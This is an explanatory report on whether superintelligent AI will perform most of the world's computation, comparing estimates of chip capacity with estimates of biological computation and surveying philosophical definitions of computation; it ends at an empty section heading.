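# Whether superintelligent AI will do most of the world's computation

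## The prediction and its parts

Some forecasters expect that artificial intelligence (AI) will become superintelligent, meaning that it far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, and will then do most of the world's computation. Computation here means the processing of information by physical things, such as laptops, data centres and brains. On some definitions, every living cell also computes when it copies a gene or responds to a chemical signal. This report calls computation by built hardware machine computation, whether or not the hardware runs AI, and computation by living things biological computation, including in the many that have no brain.

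In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the century ended. The roboticist Hans Moravec extended the idea to computation in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), where he pictured the inhabited universe turning into one computer network, full of superminds that trade with each other for memory and computing time. He gave no date for this, but Platt's *Superhumanism* (1995) reported that he expected robots of human-level intelligence by 2040. In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected the nonbiological part of human intelligence to predominate in the 2030s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated how much computation a civilisation spread across the stars could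 eventually do. In 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a summit in India that data centres could contain more than half of the world's "intellectual capacity" by the end of 2028 (*Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026).

Others doubt parts of this. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading guide to the book. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) takes the general idea seriously but repeats a warning by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber about how Kurzweil selects data.

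These people were not all forecasting the same thing. Good wrote about intelligence, Moravec about computation, and Altman about something in between. Stated in full, the prediction has four conditions:

1. Machine computation outgrows biological computation.
2. Some artificial systems become superintelligent.
3. Those systems hold most machine computation.
4. The situation lasts.

Any of the four parts could be false while others are true. Machines could do more computation than living things while running only ordinary software, such as video streaming and ad ranking. A superintelligent system could run in a single building while the rest of the world's hardware handled work like payroll and weather forecasts. The word "hold" is also ambiguous, since it can mean running on the hardware, directing what it does, or owning it.

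### Units

The quantities in this subject range from the speed of one chip to the activity of every cell on Earth, so people estimate them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. 10¹⁵ is a one followed by fifteen zeros, and 10¹⁸ is three orders of magnitude larger, or a thousand times as large. An error of a factor of two rarely matters at this scale, but a disagreement of five orders of magnitude can reverse an answer.

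For computers, the usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers stored to a limited precision. An amount of computation is given in FLOP, and a rate is given in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second. The two are easy to confuse, partly because many writers use "FLOPS" for the rate.

AI developers use computation mainly for training and inference. Training makes a model by adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data. Inference runs the model each time it answers a question or works on a task. A training run ends, so a total describes it well. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives 2.3 × 10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOP) for training OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for the later GPT-4, about 9,000 times as many. Epoch AI, a research group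 that tracks trends in AI, put the largest known run as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Inference continues for as long as the model is in use, so a rate usually describes it better.

Most of this work happens on specialised chips of many makes and speeds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds them up by converting them into H100-equivalents, a unit based on the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. For each type of chip, it divides the peak number of operations per second on low-precision 8-bit numbers by the H100's peak, then multiplies by how many of those chips exist. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

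One H100 can do 1,979 trillion of these operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), or about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Chip designers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), although perhaps only 12 to 16 million were installed and running. Multiplying the two figures gives about 4 × 10²² FLOP/s for everything sold. At that speed the whole stock would get through the Grok 4 training total in three and a half hours. (Real chips working together fall well short of their peak, so the true time would be longer.)

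The stock is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds that the capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is growth of about 2.5 times a year, or tenfold every two and a half years.

The H100-equivalent is an incomplete measure of machine computation because Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips from the largest designers, which leaves out phones, laptops and ordinary servers. It also measures a chip's theoretical capacity, which may differ a good deal from the work people get out of it. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had grown 4.6 times. So even for AI chips alone, the growth rate depends heavily on whether one counts arithmetic or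 useful output.

### The share as a product

Two of the four conditions concern shares, and the shares multiply:

*superintelligent share of all computation = (machine share of all computation) × (superintelligent share of machine computation)*

The prediction can fail even if machines do most of the world's computation and superintelligent systems do most of the machines' share. Suppose machines do 90% of the world's computation and living things do the rest. If superintelligent systems do half of the machines' computation, they do 45% of the world's total, and raising their half to 55% only brings that to 49.5%.

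The product can exceed one half only if both factors do, and if they are equal, each must exceed about 71%. If either factor is very small, the product is too, however large the other is. For example, if machines did a thousandth of all computation, superintelligent systems that ran on every chip on Earth would still do only a thousandth of the total.

Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, count every elementary molecular change with a biological function as an operation, and find that life processes far more information than all digital computers do. Someone who left out organisms without brains would find that the same machines do a larger share of the world's computation. A good part of the disagreement over the prediction is therefore about what to count.

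The machine share can also rise for reasons largely unrelated to better chips. Hutter distinguishes inward growth, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, from outward growth, in which more and more matter becomes computers. Inward growth can leave living things unaffected, but outward growth eventually competes with them for resources, so biological computation could shrink while machine computation expands.

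As for the other factor, Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI does not fully break down the rest, which probably includes capacity used by smaller developers of language models and by people running models that anyone can download. Other kinds of AI also use some of it, such as the recommender systems that choose the posts and advertisements people see online. Even if every model at those five companies had been superintelligent, superintelligent AI would still have done less than half of the world's machine computation.

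Superintelligence might not need much hardware. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, describes a leading company running about a million superintelligent copies on 6% of its computing power. If that company owned a fifth of the world's AI chips, the copies would use 1.2% of them. One could argue that the copies' share should include the company's other chips, because the copies would also decide how those were used. Their share could then be as high as 20%, which is still well below half.

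### Computation per second and computation over all time

"Most of the world's computation" can refer to the computation done per second at some date or to the total done over all time. The prediction can be true in one sense and false in the other.

A large enough late era can dominate the total of all computation, so machines' share of that total doesn't show what the world will be like in 2100. In an invented example, living things do one unit of computation a year and have done so for four billion years, which makes four billion units. Machines do a hundredth of a unit a year throughout this century, or about 1% of the century's computation. Long afterwards they reach 1,000 units a year and keep that up for ten million years, adding ten billion units. By the end of that era, machines have done roughly 70% of all computation, even counting what living things did in the meantime.

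Machines could also do most of the world's computation each year and still account for very little of the total over history. If they ran at ten times the biological rate from 2050 to 2100, they would do 91% of the world's computation in each of those years. But they would add only 500 units to the four billion that life had done, where one unit is a year of biological computation.

Some published figures are totals, and others concern a particular date. *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (Kurian, 2025) estimates a total, which ZME Science gives as about 10⁶⁰ operations by all organisms with complex cells over the Earth's lifetime. Spread evenly over 4.5 billion years, that is about 7 × 10⁴² a second. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 4 × 10²² FLOP/s of the world's AI chips, because Kurian's operations rest on a conjecture about quantum effects in protein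 fibres and are not steps of arithmetic. Bostrom's best-known figure is also a total. *Superintelligence 8* reports it as at least 10⁸⁵ operations, using the matter and energy that humanity might one day reach in space. Someone could accept that number and still think that living cells will do more computation than AI for the next few hundred years. Altman and Kurzweil made forecasts about a particular date, so events can soon confirm or refute them.

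Under both readings, it matters whether the situation lasts. Epoch AI notes that AI hardware generally stays in service for several years. Unlike cells, which replace themselves, machines would need factories and power stations to keep running if they were to keep doing most of the computation. Epoch AI also doubts that the leading developers can go on expanding their computing power at the recent pace without an economic transformation, but a slowdown would delay machines overtaking life and would not reverse it afterwards.

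### Computation, power and minds

AI could do most of the world's computation without holding most of the power. If Lloyd and Reilly's count is right, living cells already do most of the information processing on Earth, yet this does not stop people from clearing forests. Among machines, a small program that approves bank loans may affect people's lives more than a data centre that sorts holiday videos. Davis criticises Bostrom's book for a related assumption, that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. A forecast of AI's share of computation is therefore not enough to tell whether AI systems will take control.

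Counting minds gives another result, because the number of minds depends on how much computation each one needs. *Superintelligence 8* equates Bostrom's 10⁸⁵ operations with 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives, where an emulation is a working software copy of a brain. That implies 10²⁷ operations per life. If each life took a tenth of that, the same hardware would support ten times as many.

Something similar is already happening with AI models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the hardware available for inference grows about 2.5 times a year, while the computation needed to run a model of given ability falls about tenfold. Together these could let the number of AI systems at work grow 25 times a year, much faster than the computation that runs them. Computation could also grow faster than the number of systems, if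 a developer used a whole data centre to run one very large system. That system would count as a single mind, though it might do more computation than a city of people.

Digital minds also don't have to be superintelligent. Pablo (2022), in an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, cites Bostrom's estimate that the reachable stars could sustain about 10³⁵ biological humans or about 10⁵⁸ digital human minds. In the digital case, machines would do nearly all the computation. But if those minds were about as intelligent as people are now, and nothing smarter used most of the hardware, the prediction would still be false.

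## What counts as a computation

Both shares in the prediction are fractions of the world's total computation, and people disagree about which physical processes count. The mathematical theory of computation doesn't settle this, because it deals with abstract machines such as the Turing machine, which rewrites symbols on an endless tape by following a list of instructions. *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* (Maley, 2023) compares the theory to number theory, which can't be used to count the clouds in the sky until someone has decided what counts as one cloud.

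The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* notes that a river doesn't necessarily compute just because scientists can model it on a computer. The main definitions of computation range from counting every physical process to counting only a few special mechanisms. Machines' share of the world's computation is almost zero on the widest definition and could be very large on the narrowest.

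### If every physical process computes

Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, takes the widest view in *Computational capacity of the universe*, arguing that all physical systems hold information and process it whenever they change. For instance, the spin of an atomic nucleus can represent a 0 or a 1, so flipping the spin also flips a bit.

Under this view, there is an upper limit on how fast anything can compute. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, treat a move between two orthogonal states (states that a measurement can tell apart with certainty) as one elementary step of computation. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that the shortest time such a move can take depends on the system's average energy.

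The proof is short. In quantum mechanics, the state of an isolated system combines energy levels E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on, where each level has a weight pₙ and the weights add up to one. Take the lowest level as zero. As time passes, the part of the state at each level turns like a clock hand, at a speed of Eₙ/ħ, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant (about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds). Two sums measure how much the state at time t still overlaps with the starting state:

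*C = Σ pₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ)* and *D = Σ pₙ sin(Eₙt/ħ)*

The system has reached an orthogonal state only when C and D are both zero. For any x that isn't negative, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Putting Eₙt/ħ in place of x and taking the weighted sum over all levels gives

*C ≥ 1 − (2/π)(Et/ħ) − (2/π)D*

where E is the average energy. When C and D are zero, this becomes 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ), so t can't be less than πħ/(2E).

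A system with average energy E can change state at most 2E/(πħ) times a second. It can reach that rate only by alternating between two states. Margolus and Levitin show that a system passing through a long sequence of distinct states can change state at most half as fast.

Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* calculates the maximum speed of a one-kilogram laptop. A kilogram has about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules of energy (E = mc²), which allows about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. This total doesn't depend on the laptop's design, because a thousand logic gates sharing the energy would each run a thousand times more slowly than one gate using all of it. Real computers are far slower than the limit because nearly all of their energy is in the mass of their particles, where it isn't used for logic, and because they use billions of electrons to store one bit.

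Lloyd applies the same limit to the universe. The energy available is the energy density of matter, ρc², times the volume that light could have crossed since the big bang, roughly (ct)³. Multiplying that energy by the universe's age, t, and dividing by ħ gives ρc⁵t⁴/ħ, or about 10¹²⁰ operations so far. Lloyd estimated that all the computers people had built by the early 2000s had done at most about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

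Lloyd's figure of 10¹²⁰ operations has three interpretations. It is the maximum that all the matter in the universe could have performed, and the minimum that a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe. Lloyd regards both of these interpretations as uncontroversial. He is more cautious about the third, that the universe has actually performed 10¹²⁰ operations, which he offers to anyone who chooses to see the universe as computing.

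Only that last reading gives a total from which to take shares, and under it, neither life nor AI could ever dominate. The limit depends only on energy, and nearly all the energy of ordinary matter is in its mass, so a system's share of the computation is its share of the mass. Kurian cites a census estimate of about 550 billion tonnes of carbon in all living things, roughly a ten-billionth of the Earth's mass. If each of the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 comes with ten kilograms of hardware, together they make up about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the Earth's mass.

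If computation is measured by mass, a kilogram of chips counts for as much as a kilogram of gravel, so better chips wouldn't raise AI's share. AI could do half of the Earth's computation only if its hardware made up half of the planet's mass, and the Sun, with over 99% of the solar system's mass, would still do far more. Turning whole planets into computers would add nothing to the total, because on this view the rock was already computing at the same rate.

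One objection is that the limit is only a maximum, which a system may not reach. Margolus and Levitin point out that an isolated atom at one exact energy level never moves to an orthogonal state. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that can reach the limit and finds that all of them are very special. A system can't reach it if its state gives some probability to every quantum possibility, as the state of ordinary warm matter does. So a kilogram of gravel performs far fewer than 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

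Philosophers also object that calling something a computer explains little if rocks and laptops are computers in the same sense. Defenders of the view can reply that rocks and laptops perform very different computations, and that the explanation lies in this difference. This may be right, but it doesn't solve the problem for the prediction, which is about the total amount of computation, regardless of kind.

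### If any object runs any program

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object carries out every finite-state automaton, a simple abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states according to rules. Chalmers (1996) explains and rejects this argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*. Gravity and radiation from outside keep changing a rock, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. We can divide the rock's history from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages and compare it with an automaton that alternates between states A and B. If we label the odd-numbered stages A and the even-numbered stages B, the rock goes through ABABABA, as the automaton would. Other labels would match the rock to other automata.

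*Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 1990) reached a similar conclusion with less detail. Searle said the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He accepted that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. His deeper point was that 0s and 1s aren't physical features like mass, because something is a symbol only if someone treats it as one.

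If Putnam is right, the world's computation has no definite total, since every pebble runs any number of programs. Searle argued that physical states are symbols only if people treat them as symbols. People treat the voltages in chips that way, but hardly ever the molecules in a bacterium. One could therefore argue that machines already do almost all of the world's computation, and that people do the rest in their heads or on paper.

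### If the right causal structure is needed

Chalmers replies to Putnam that the rock matches only a single run of the automaton. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to go from its A state to its B state however it got into A. But a gust of wind at 12:03 could have sent it into some other state. An automaton may also have states that a particular run never reaches, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those.

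Chalmers admits this isn't enough. An object that contains a reliable clock and a dial (a part that stays in whatever position it is set to) meets the conditions for every automaton that takes no input. He therefore adds structure with what he calls a combinatorial state automaton. Each of its states has several components, each component has its own region of the physical object, and the components affect one another according to rules. An object could meet these conditions trivially only if every component recorded the histories of all the others. With three components, such a record would become about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer within 100 steps, so no real object could store it.

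Some critics ask why things that never happen should matter. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker form of Putnam's claim, in which every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given run of a program over a limited time. Chalmers also mentions a puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. It would be odd if blocking a connection in a part of someone's brain that was inactive at the time changed what the person was experiencing.

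Both objections have some force against the idea that computation produces minds. They have less force when the aim is to count computations, because it seems reasonable to ask what a device would have done with other inputs. For example, a calculator that always shows 4 is not adding, even when someone enters 2 + 2.

A bigger difficulty for the prediction is that Chalmers's account doesn't give a single number for how much computation an object does. Chalmers accepts that every object implements some trivial automaton and that a brain implements many automata at once, at different levels of detail. His account can be used to settle whether a chip is running a certain program. But two people who describe the same chip at different levels of detail will correctly count different numbers of steps per second.

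### If computing has to be a function

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has a narrower account, on which a system computes only if it is a mechanism with the function of computing, as a heart has the function of pumping blood. Its parts must also follow a rule that depends only on certain physical differences. A calculator's circuits, for example, respond to voltages, whatever the colour or weight of the wires. Philosophers call this medium independence, because another material could do the same job if it had the right kinds of physical difference.

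Piccinini (2018) argues in *Physical Computation* that a system can compute without processing information or representing anything, although people often take him to be saying that computers are information-processing devices. His account also allows for mistakes. If a faulty calculator gives 5 as the sum of 2 and 2, it has failed to compute the sum, whereas on a purely causal account it has correctly computed some other function.

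Maley argues that Piccinini's account counts either too many things as computing or too few. A cylinder lock has a function, and its rule depends only on the heights along the key, whatever metal the key is made of. If that is enough, then locks compute, and so do lawn sprinklers and bicycle gears. A stricter account could require the rule to be defined independently of any medium from the start, as a computer program's rules are. But then brains wouldn't compute, because nobody wrote such a definition for neurons. Coelho Mollo, in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*, finds a related tension in the account, because a part's function depends on its physical properties, most of which medium independence sets aside.

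Counting locks would hardly change the world's total computation, since they do so little of it. Excluding brains would change it much more. If nothing in nature computes, machines already do all of the world's computation, and the first condition of the prediction is true by definition.

### Five test cases

The four positions give these verdicts on a rock, a ribosome (the part of a cell that builds proteins), a brain, and an AI chip that is either busy or switched on with no work to do:

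| | Everything computes | Any object runs any program | Causal structure | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Yes | Yes | Only trivially | No |
| Ribosome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Brain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but disputed |
| Busy chip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Idle chip | Yes, as much as a busy one | Yes | Yes, but it does little | Able to, but not doing so |

A rock warming in the morning sun doesn't compute just because someone could label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1. The sun drives the change, and in the evening the same temperature would lead to a lower one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another way to exclude the rock, from Anderson and Piccinini (2024). Under their test, knowing a system's exact physical state should not help anyone predict its next steps better than knowing the state's label. The rock fails because its exact temperature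 shows which 0 or 1 in the series it has reached, and the label alone does not.

The ribosome is the hardest case. It reads a strand of RNA three letters at a time and adds the amino acid that matches each triplet. With different letters it would have added different amino acids, so it has the causal structure Chalmers asks for. It also follows a rule that looks digital. However, the cell needs an actual protein, and the same sequence in another material would be useless to it. A reader raised a similar question in response to *Does Computation Require Representation?*, Piccinini's post on a philosophy blog, and thought that even simple enzymes might count as computing.

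*Natural Intelligence* counts ordinary metabolic reactions as operations. Maley gives burning methane as a clear example of a reaction that isn't a computation. If metabolic reactions aren't computations either, most of life's operations should be removed from the total, though those of ribosomes and neurons might still count.

Most people who write about the subject accept that brains compute, but *the case against medium independence* (2024) gives a reason to doubt it. Medium independence is never the most efficient way to process information, because it leaves some of a material's abilities unused. Brains are under strong pressure to save energy, so we would expect them to exploit the particular properties of their cells.

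The idle chip matters most for the statistics because Epoch AI's figures measure capacity, so they count it in full even though it does almost no operations. Shiller (2026) notes in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that any estimate of the operations AI systems perform depends heavily on utilization, the share of hardware capacity in use. Comparing chips at their peak with cells at their actual rate of activity therefore favours the chips.

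### Event counts and task-equivalent counts

Estimates of the world's computation use two kinds of count. An event count adds up elementary physical changes, such as a chemical bond forming or a transistor switching. A task-equivalent count is the number of machine operations needed to do the same job, such as matching the abilities of a brain.

*Natural Intelligence* measures computation by counting events. It calls each molecular change it counts a bio-op, and describes the switching of a transistor as the matching operation in a machine. The count for a single brain varies by a factor of millions, depending on which events one includes. *Natural Intelligence* gives a few times 10¹² operations a second if only the information in nerve impulses counts, 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ if each firing of a neuron or synapse counts, and about 10¹⁹ if each neurotransmitter molecule that acts at a synapse counts.

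Event counts for machines have the same problem. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd assumed that each computer performed 10⁵ elementary operations per clock cycle, which came to about 10²³ a second for all the computers of the time. He deliberately erred on the high side. More than twenty years later, *Natural Intelligence* estimated that the world's machines performed only 10²⁰ to 10²² operations a second. The later estimate is lower because it assumes ten to a hundred billion operations a second for each processor, far fewer than the number of times its transistors switch.

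The H100 shows how large the difference can be. It has about 80 billion transistors and runs at a little under two billion cycles a second. If we assume that a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second. Twenty million such chips would make 3 × 10²⁶ switches a second, which is at least ten thousand times the figure in *Natural Intelligence* for all the world's machines combined. This is still well below the paper's estimate for life, but the gap is much smaller than the one the paper reports.

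There is no fixed rate for converting switches or bio-ops to FLOP, even for a single chip. On the assumption above, each 8-bit operation on an H100 takes about 7,000 switches, but this number would change with the design of the chip and the type of work. It also changes with precision, because arithmetic on shorter numbers needs less circuitry. A developer can roughly double the FLOP/s of the same H100 by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

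The rate can differ enormously between machines and living things, in either direction. Most people need several seconds to multiply two long numbers in their heads, so as a calculator the brain is worth less than one FLOP/s, despite its 10¹⁹ molecular events. But the same brain recognises a face in a fraction of a second, a task that would take a computer a great many operations. The task-equivalent count for a brain also falls when programmers find a more efficient method, although nothing in the brain has changed.

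Simulation tends to give a higher rate. A bacterium contains about 10¹¹ atoms, and simulations that follow individual atoms usually advance in steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. Simulating one second of the bacterium's life would therefore take about 10²⁶ updates to atomic positions, each of which requires many FLOP. The bacterium itself runs on about a trillionth of a watt, enough to change only a few million strong chemical bonds in that second. But few people would need the position of every atom. If a program only had to sense sugar and decide when to change direction, a few hundred operations a second would probably be enough.

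## How much computation living cells perform

Published estimates of how much all life on Earth computes range from about 10³³ to more than 10⁴¹ operations a second. They differ so much because one counts changes to chemical bonds, another counts letters of DNA that cells read, and a third counts flashes of ultraviolet light in protein fibres.

Energy provides a check on all of them. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a minimum called the Landauer limit. In *The free energy requirements of biological organisms; implications for evolution*, Wolpert (2016) used the sunlight falling on the Earth to calculate an upper limit on how fast the biosphere (all living things together) can compute. The planet receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. If life used all of it and worked at the Landauer limit, it could erase about 6 × 10³⁷ bits a second.

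Two of the three estimates are above this. They could still be right, because a step that erases no information can in principle use less energy. But anyone who defends them has to explain how life could perform so many operations with the energy it has.

### Reading DNA

Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, compared the biosphere to a supercomputer whose memory is all the DNA on Earth and whose speed is the rate at which cells copy that DNA into RNA (transcription). To estimate the amount of DNA, they multiplied the number of cells in each group of organisms by the average length of the genome. Bacteria and other organisms without a cell nucleus have 5 × 10³⁰ cells, with an average of 3.2 million DNA letters each, for a total of 1.6 × 10³¹ megabases (millions of letters). Plants have far fewer cells but much longer genomes, and hold 3.6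 × 10³¹ megabases. The total for all life was 5.3 × 10³¹ megabases, with an uncertainty of 3.6 × 10³¹. Cruder estimates, based on the DNA in soil and water or on the Earth's organic carbon, were of the same order of magnitude.

Later papers cite the biosphere's speed as 10²⁴ or as 10³⁹ letters a second, and both numbers are in the original. The abstract gives 10²⁴ as a rate that the biosphere exceeds. The main text gives 10³⁹ as the potential speed if cells transcribed all their DNA at once, at 30 letters a second:

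*5.3 × 10³⁷ letters × 30 per second ≈ 1.6 × 10³⁹ letters per second*

Nobody knows how much DNA is in use at any moment. Fast-growing *E. coli* bacteria use about a quarter of their genes, and Landenmark and colleagues expect the share in nature to be much smaller. The multiplication gives too high a figure even for a maximum, because thirty letters a second is the speed of one copying enzyme. Applying that speed to every letter assumes that each letter has its own enzyme, but a real enzyme covers a few dozen letters.

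Scharf and Witkowski (2023) calculated in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* that the higher figure would require 10²⁰ watts, at about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per letter. That is a thousand times the sunlight that the Earth's surface absorbs, and a million times the roughly 100 terawatts (10¹⁴ watts) that the biosphere uses.

They then estimated a lower rate from the power that real cells use. A typical bacterium would need about 10⁻¹¹ watts to transcribe its whole genome at once, but microbes in places with little energy live on 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ watts or less. At most about one letter in ten million can therefore be transcribed at a time, which brings the world total below 10³⁰ to 10³² letters a second.

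This estimate may be too low. Cells in a leaf use far more power than starved microbes. Scharf and Witkowski also assume that bacteria and similar cells hold most of the world's DNA, while the 2015 figures give plants about twice as much as those cells. Still, if life used its entire 100 terawatts for transcription, at the same energy per letter, the total would only reach 10³³.

Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues estimated in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (2017) that the Earth's cells copy about 2.5 × 10²⁹ letters of DNA a second to reproduce. They also calculated that cells add about 2 × 10³⁰ amino acids a second to proteins, assuming that bacteria grow as slowly as the slowest known kinds. Much of the Earth's living matter hardly grows at all, and the researchers warn that the totals could shift by many orders of magnitude with the size and growth rate of the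 average cell.

### Changing chemical bonds

*Natural Intelligence* estimates life's computation from its energy supply. After losses to reflection and absorption, 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight are available to living things, and photosynthesis captures 1% to 3% of that, or roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ watts. Breaking a covalent bond, the strong kind that holds a molecule together, takes 1 to 3 electronvolts (one electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). Hydrogen bonds are about ten times weaker. Dividing the captured power by 0.1 to 1 electronvolt gives 6 × 10³² to 6 × 10³⁴ molecular changes, or "bio-ops", a second, which Lloyd and Reilly round to between 10³³ and 10³⁵. Over four billion years, this comes to between 10⁵⁰ and 10⁵² bio-ops.

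The division is correct, but it assumes each bond change uses the full energy of the bond. A reaction that breaks one bond and forms another of similar strength uses only the difference in energy between them. Some reactions in cells run back and forth many times using almost no net energy, so the number of bond changes could be higher than the estimate.

The estimate could also be lower. For a single person, the same paper assumes that only 1% to 10% of the body's 100 watts goes directly into bio-ops, because metabolism is inefficient, but it makes no such deduction for the biosphere. Applying the same percentages there would lower the range to 6 × 10³⁰ to 6 × 10³³.

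Because of an arithmetic error, *Natural Intelligence* puts a person at 10²⁰ to 10²² bio-ops a second, which is more than ten times too high. Dividing one to ten watts by 0.1 to 1 electronvolt gives between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²⁰. The paper also puts all the world's computers at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations a second, and concludes that one human body matches them. With the corrected figure, a body does somewhat less than the computers on average, though the ranges still overlap.

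The correction also undermines the claim that the brain does at most a few percent of the body's bio-ops. The paper's count for the brain is 10¹⁹ bio-ops a second, the product of 10¹¹ neurons, 10 firings a second, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10,000 signalling molecules per synapse. That is about 2% of the highest corrected estimate for the whole body, but more than the lowest.

The paper's figure for the power consumption of data centres in the United States also can't be right. The paper gives about half a terawatt, ten times what Americans consume as food, and cites a 2024 report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Half a terawatt is roughly the average output of all the power stations in the country. According to the paper's own notes, all the world's computing consumes about a tenth of a terawatt. Even if all of that computing were in the United States, it would use only about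 three times the energy in Americans' food.

Neither slip affects the estimate for the biosphere. The earlier doubt about whether metabolic reactions are computations is more serious. Scharf and Witkowski say that making ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, is arguably not an informational process, although it powers others that are. Bio-ops include making ATP. If only building proteins counted, at the slow rate that Kempes and colleagues calculated, at most about 0.2% of the bio-ops would remain.

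### Flashes in protein fibres

Kurian gets a much higher number from the cytoskeleton, the network of protein fibres that gives a cell its shape. Some of these fibres are hollow tubes called microtubules. They contain large, regular arrays of tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light. When many tryptophan molecules share the energy of a single photon, they can release it much faster than one molecule would alone, an effect called superradiance. Kurian treats the maximum release rate for a bundle of fibres, about 10¹³ a second, as the number of logical operations the bundle performs each second.

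The rest is multiplication. Organisms whose cells have a nucleus contain about 465 billion tonnes of carbon. At a billionth of a gram per cell, that makes 4.65 × 10²⁶ cells, and Kurian assumes 100 superradiant fibres in each:

*4.65 × 10²⁶ cells × 100 fibres × 10¹³ per second ≈ 5 × 10⁴¹ operations per second*

The paper rounds this rate to roughly 10⁴¹ operations per second. Over the Earth's 4.5 billion years, the unrounded rate adds up to about 7 × 10⁵⁸ operations, but the paper gives a total of 10⁶⁰.

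The difference matters for Kurian's main conjecture, that life's total equals the age of the universe divided by the Planck time. The Planck time, about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, is a unit built from the constants of gravity, light and quantum physics. The division gives 8 × 10⁶⁰, about 120 times the 7 × 10⁵⁸ that Kurian's own inputs give. Kurian also conjectures that the square of life's total equals the roughly 10¹²⁰ operations the universe could have performed, but the square of 7 × 10⁵⁸ is about 200 times too small.

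Kurian works only in orders of magnitude, and different inputs could close the gap. For example, Landenmark and colleagues used a much lower mass for a plant cell, which would give about ten times as many cells. On the other hand, most of the 465 billion tonnes is in land plants, which have existed for only about a tenth of the Earth's history. When the inputs can vary this much, a rough match between two large numbers is weak evidence that they are connected.

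The energy problem is much worse than a factor of 120. Each release involves an ultraviolet photon of about 4.4 electronvolts, or 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. At 5 × 10⁴¹ releases a second, the photons would carry more than 3 × 10²³ watts, which is about two million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth and nearly a thousandth of the Sun's total output.

In the experiment Kurian relies on, even whole microtubules re-emitted fewer than a fifth of the photons that their tryptophan absorbed. Life would therefore need new photons for most absorptions, even if one fibre could absorb a photon that another released. If life turned all the energy it captures into ultraviolet photons, it could make only about 10³² to 10³³ of them a second.

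Kurian finds that a human brain working at the full superradiant rate would give off up to 10⁵ watts while correcting errors. Over 30 years, this would use up only 0.1% of the energy in the brain's mass, which Kurian considers sustainable. But a real brain gets its energy from food and uses about 20 watts. The figure of 10⁴¹ is therefore best read as the rate at which the fibres could flash given unlimited ultraviolet light.

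### Whether the flashes process information

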